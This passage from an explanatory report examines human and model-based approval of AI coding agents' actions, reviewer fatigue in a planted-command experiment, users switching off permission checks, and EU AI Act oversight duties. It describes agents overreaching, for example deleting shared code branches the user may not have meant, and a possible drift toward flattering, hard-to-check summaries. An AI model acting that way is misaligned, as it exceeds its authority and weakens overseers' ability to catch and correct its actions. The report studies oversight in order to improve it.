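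Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment. If it does not, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla would then still owe about $170 million, including about $128 million in punitive damages, although the jury put two-thirds of the responsibility for the crash on the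 driver.

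## Human approval of AI agents and the laws that rely on it

A driver supervising Autopilot watches it steer and change speed, but an AI agent can do almost anything a computer can, and the person supervising it is often busy with other work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's interface for outside developers are in software engineering, so most of the evidence on supervision comes from coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

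### How developers bound an agent's authority

The simplest bound is a permission list, a fixed rule that always allows certain kinds of action, such as reading a file, and may always forbid others. Developers often pair it with a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer in which the agent can work freely. According to OpenAI, the sandbox determines where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which files stay protected. For anything beyond those limits, the software can prompt the user and wait for approval, or a separate AI model can judge whether the action should go ahead, which gives that model limited discretion.

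A list can't take account of what the user wanted. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of some code. The agent moved to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The same command would have been fine if the user had clearly asked for it. Claude Code's auto mode therefore uses a list to allow actions that can't change anything, allows edits to the project's own files because the user can review them later, and has a model judge the rest.

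*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a fixed boundary that required no judgment. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but were left to the discretion of a reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three questions reached a person.

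### Approval rates and a test with planted commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These high rates don't by themselves prove that users are rubber-stamping, because most prompts concern harmless commands. OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, yet it denied 90% of the overreaching actions in one OpenAI test. Human approval should be judged by whether people reject the right requests, just as doctors' overrides of drug alerts should be judged by which alerts they override.

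To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually have run. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode's model blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
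|---|---|---|
| Model blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Model allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the model, the two together would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the model alone. People might still help if they saw fewer prompts, since someone who sees three a day may read them more carefully than someone who sees a hundred.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Complacency could explain the drop, and so could effort crowd-out, if testers had decided that reading prompts wasn't worth their time. The sessions that reached 50 prompts may also have belonged to people who clicked through quickly from the start. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure.

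The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. In its earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, the model missed 17%, or about nine, which was worse than its results on artificial cases.

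Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the sample left out every session the safety systems had missed.

This evidence compares a model's judgment with a person's, and the agent had the same discretion in both cases. The experiment did not test using a fixed list to decide which commands to approve. Since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, a short list of forbidden commands might also have stopped many of them. Anthropic has kept some firm rules. For example, auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and it returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

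#### What users do about the prompts

People who find permission prompts annoying may find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

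A fixed rule written by a safety team is therefore different from one written by an impatient user. Checks by a model also need to be compared with at least two alternatives, no checks and careful human review. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. The experiment suggests that the second group is small.

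Strict controls can lead people to choose having none. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar model check at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many of those blocks were justified, so the lower figure means users are interrupted less, but not necessarily that the controls are as safe.

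### Supervision by experienced users

In Anthropic's records from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

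Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder emphasises that they don't intervene much more often. Part of the increase in interruptions would happen even if nobody watched more closely, because users who approve each step can reject a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much (17%). These are ordinary parts of working with an assistant, and they don't show how many dangerous mistakes users caught. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

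Human oversight also depends partly on the agent's own judgment about when to stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps if it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask important ones.

### Measurements and predictions about worn-out overseers

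Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper gathers other people's research and reports no new experiment.

In the most relevant research cited, experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's figures make the first habit more worrying. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, so the plan gets most of their scrutiny. If the agent then departs from the plan, it does so when they are paying least attention. Users probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, however, so the 39% doesn't measure mistakes caught.

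The paper's other evidence is less relevant. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from checking an agent's work. Developers' accounts of their own boredom are more relevant, but they can't establish a lasting loss of skill. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is evidence of fading attention rather than deskilling. Studies of deskilling in other fields have conflicting results, as with the Polish and Japanese studies of endoscopists.

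Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a possible feedback loop, though they don't measure it. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could favour agents that produce them, which would make the next version harder to scrutinise. This is plausible because people already tend to prefer models that flatter them. One way to test it would be to compare successive agents' summaries with logs of what the agents did.

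Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. Anthropic's records show that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, but nobody has planted errors to test whether experienced users catch more of them than new users do.

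### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must supply each system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, which the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

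The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. In the early flight-simulator experiment, students doubted their computer aid but still relied on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 usually also requires two people to verify each match separately. Adding a second crew member made no difference in the simulator, but those pairs worked together, so separate checks could work better.

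These duties don't apply yet. The original start date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it, as the National Law Review explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
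| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The wording of Article 14 did not change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply as part of the reason for the changes it made. It also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough. An ordinary coding assistant doesn't obviously fit either row of the table, so Article 14 may never cover the prompts that developers readily approve.

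Regulators will have to work out how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional tests can't easily deal with human oversight. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements. One possible test is to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and count how many the overseers catch.

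### Whether review corrects a flawed system or excuses it

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 risk-score experiment with Yiling Chen, later reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), Green found that this oversight often fails to provide meaningful control. The person overseeing the system may legitimise its output without correcting it.

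That could leave people worse off. Suppose, for example, that a system wrongly refuses 100 benefit claims a month and a reviewer catches 14 of the mistakes, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. Claimants are better off than they would be with the same system and no reviewer. But if the agency could not have defended using the system without a reviewer, then having a reviewer led to 86 people a month wrongly being refused benefits. Boeing's 737 MAX safety assessment had a similar effect because it relied on pilots to respond promptly.

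The example depends on the agency having a better alternative. If the old process wrongly refused 200 claims a month, the flawed system with its weak reviewer would be an improvement. A review of policies can't show which situation is more common, since that requires error data from before and after each system was introduced.

A mistaken decision to adopt a system can take years to undo. Dedyaev describes Michigan's MiDAS, a system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. It was switched on by a single administrative decision, and reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev also notes that an official can soften a rule for one person, but once the rule is in software, someone has to redesign the system to soften it. This is an argument for leaving discretion with officials, but it counts against crude fixed rules at least as much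 as against AI systems with judgment.

#### The European Data Protection Supervisor's list

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has collected mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) includes these:

| Mistaken assumption | Example the EDPS gives |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Tesla's fatal 2016 crash into a lorry |
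| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker that missed signs of serious illness |
| The system doesn't influence the person's judgment | Radiologists who followed wrong mammogram grades |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham who often followed a reoffending score |
| The person has the authority to decide | An advisory group with no power to change the algorithm behind UK exam grades in 2020 |
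| People and machines do better together | The Boeing 737 MAX |

The examples vary in quality. The Durham officers' frequent agreement with the score doesn't show that they agreed when it was wrong, and the 97% approval rate has the same weakness. The EDPS describes the 737 MAX pilots as distrusting MCAS and hesitating to override it, but the Lion Air crews' manual didn't mention MCAS. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses are much better evidence against the last assumption.

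The EDPS deliberately includes systems that follow fixed rules, so most of the list isn't specific to machine discretion. The assumption about unusual cases is the most relevant to AI agents, because an agent with judgment has to recognise that it can't handle a case before it can ask for help. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Organisations would then at least have to ask how accurate the system is without a reviewer.

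### When review can work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from giving reviewers an impossible job. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, and that the organisation has to provide time, resources and clear responsibilities. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so their framework for designing it doesn't show that it works.

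The best supporting case comes from Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff were less likely to follow faulty risk scores. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also did better than the AI where it was completely uncertain. In both cases, reviewers had evidence that the system lacked, about the family in the first and from the web in the second.

Time and authority seem to help less without such evidence. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority, but most still did worse than the algorithm. Too little time can also make review meaningless, as with the Shanghai pharmacists' 30-second checks.

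Mitchell and colleagues suggest many ways to improve human review. For example, an agent could finish a whole unit of work and present all its changes together instead of asking about each command. Employers could schedule breaks, plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and reward staff for more than output. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

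As a rough estimate from Anthropic's results, frequent breaks would keep testers catching about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5% if fatigue caused the whole decline during a session. The other 83% would need a different remedy, such as better information about what a command would do. An experiment could compare remedies by giving some reviewers more time, others more evidence and others fewer prompts, and planting the same dangerous commands for all of them. This would be fairly easy to run with coding agents, because only the text of a prompt has to change.
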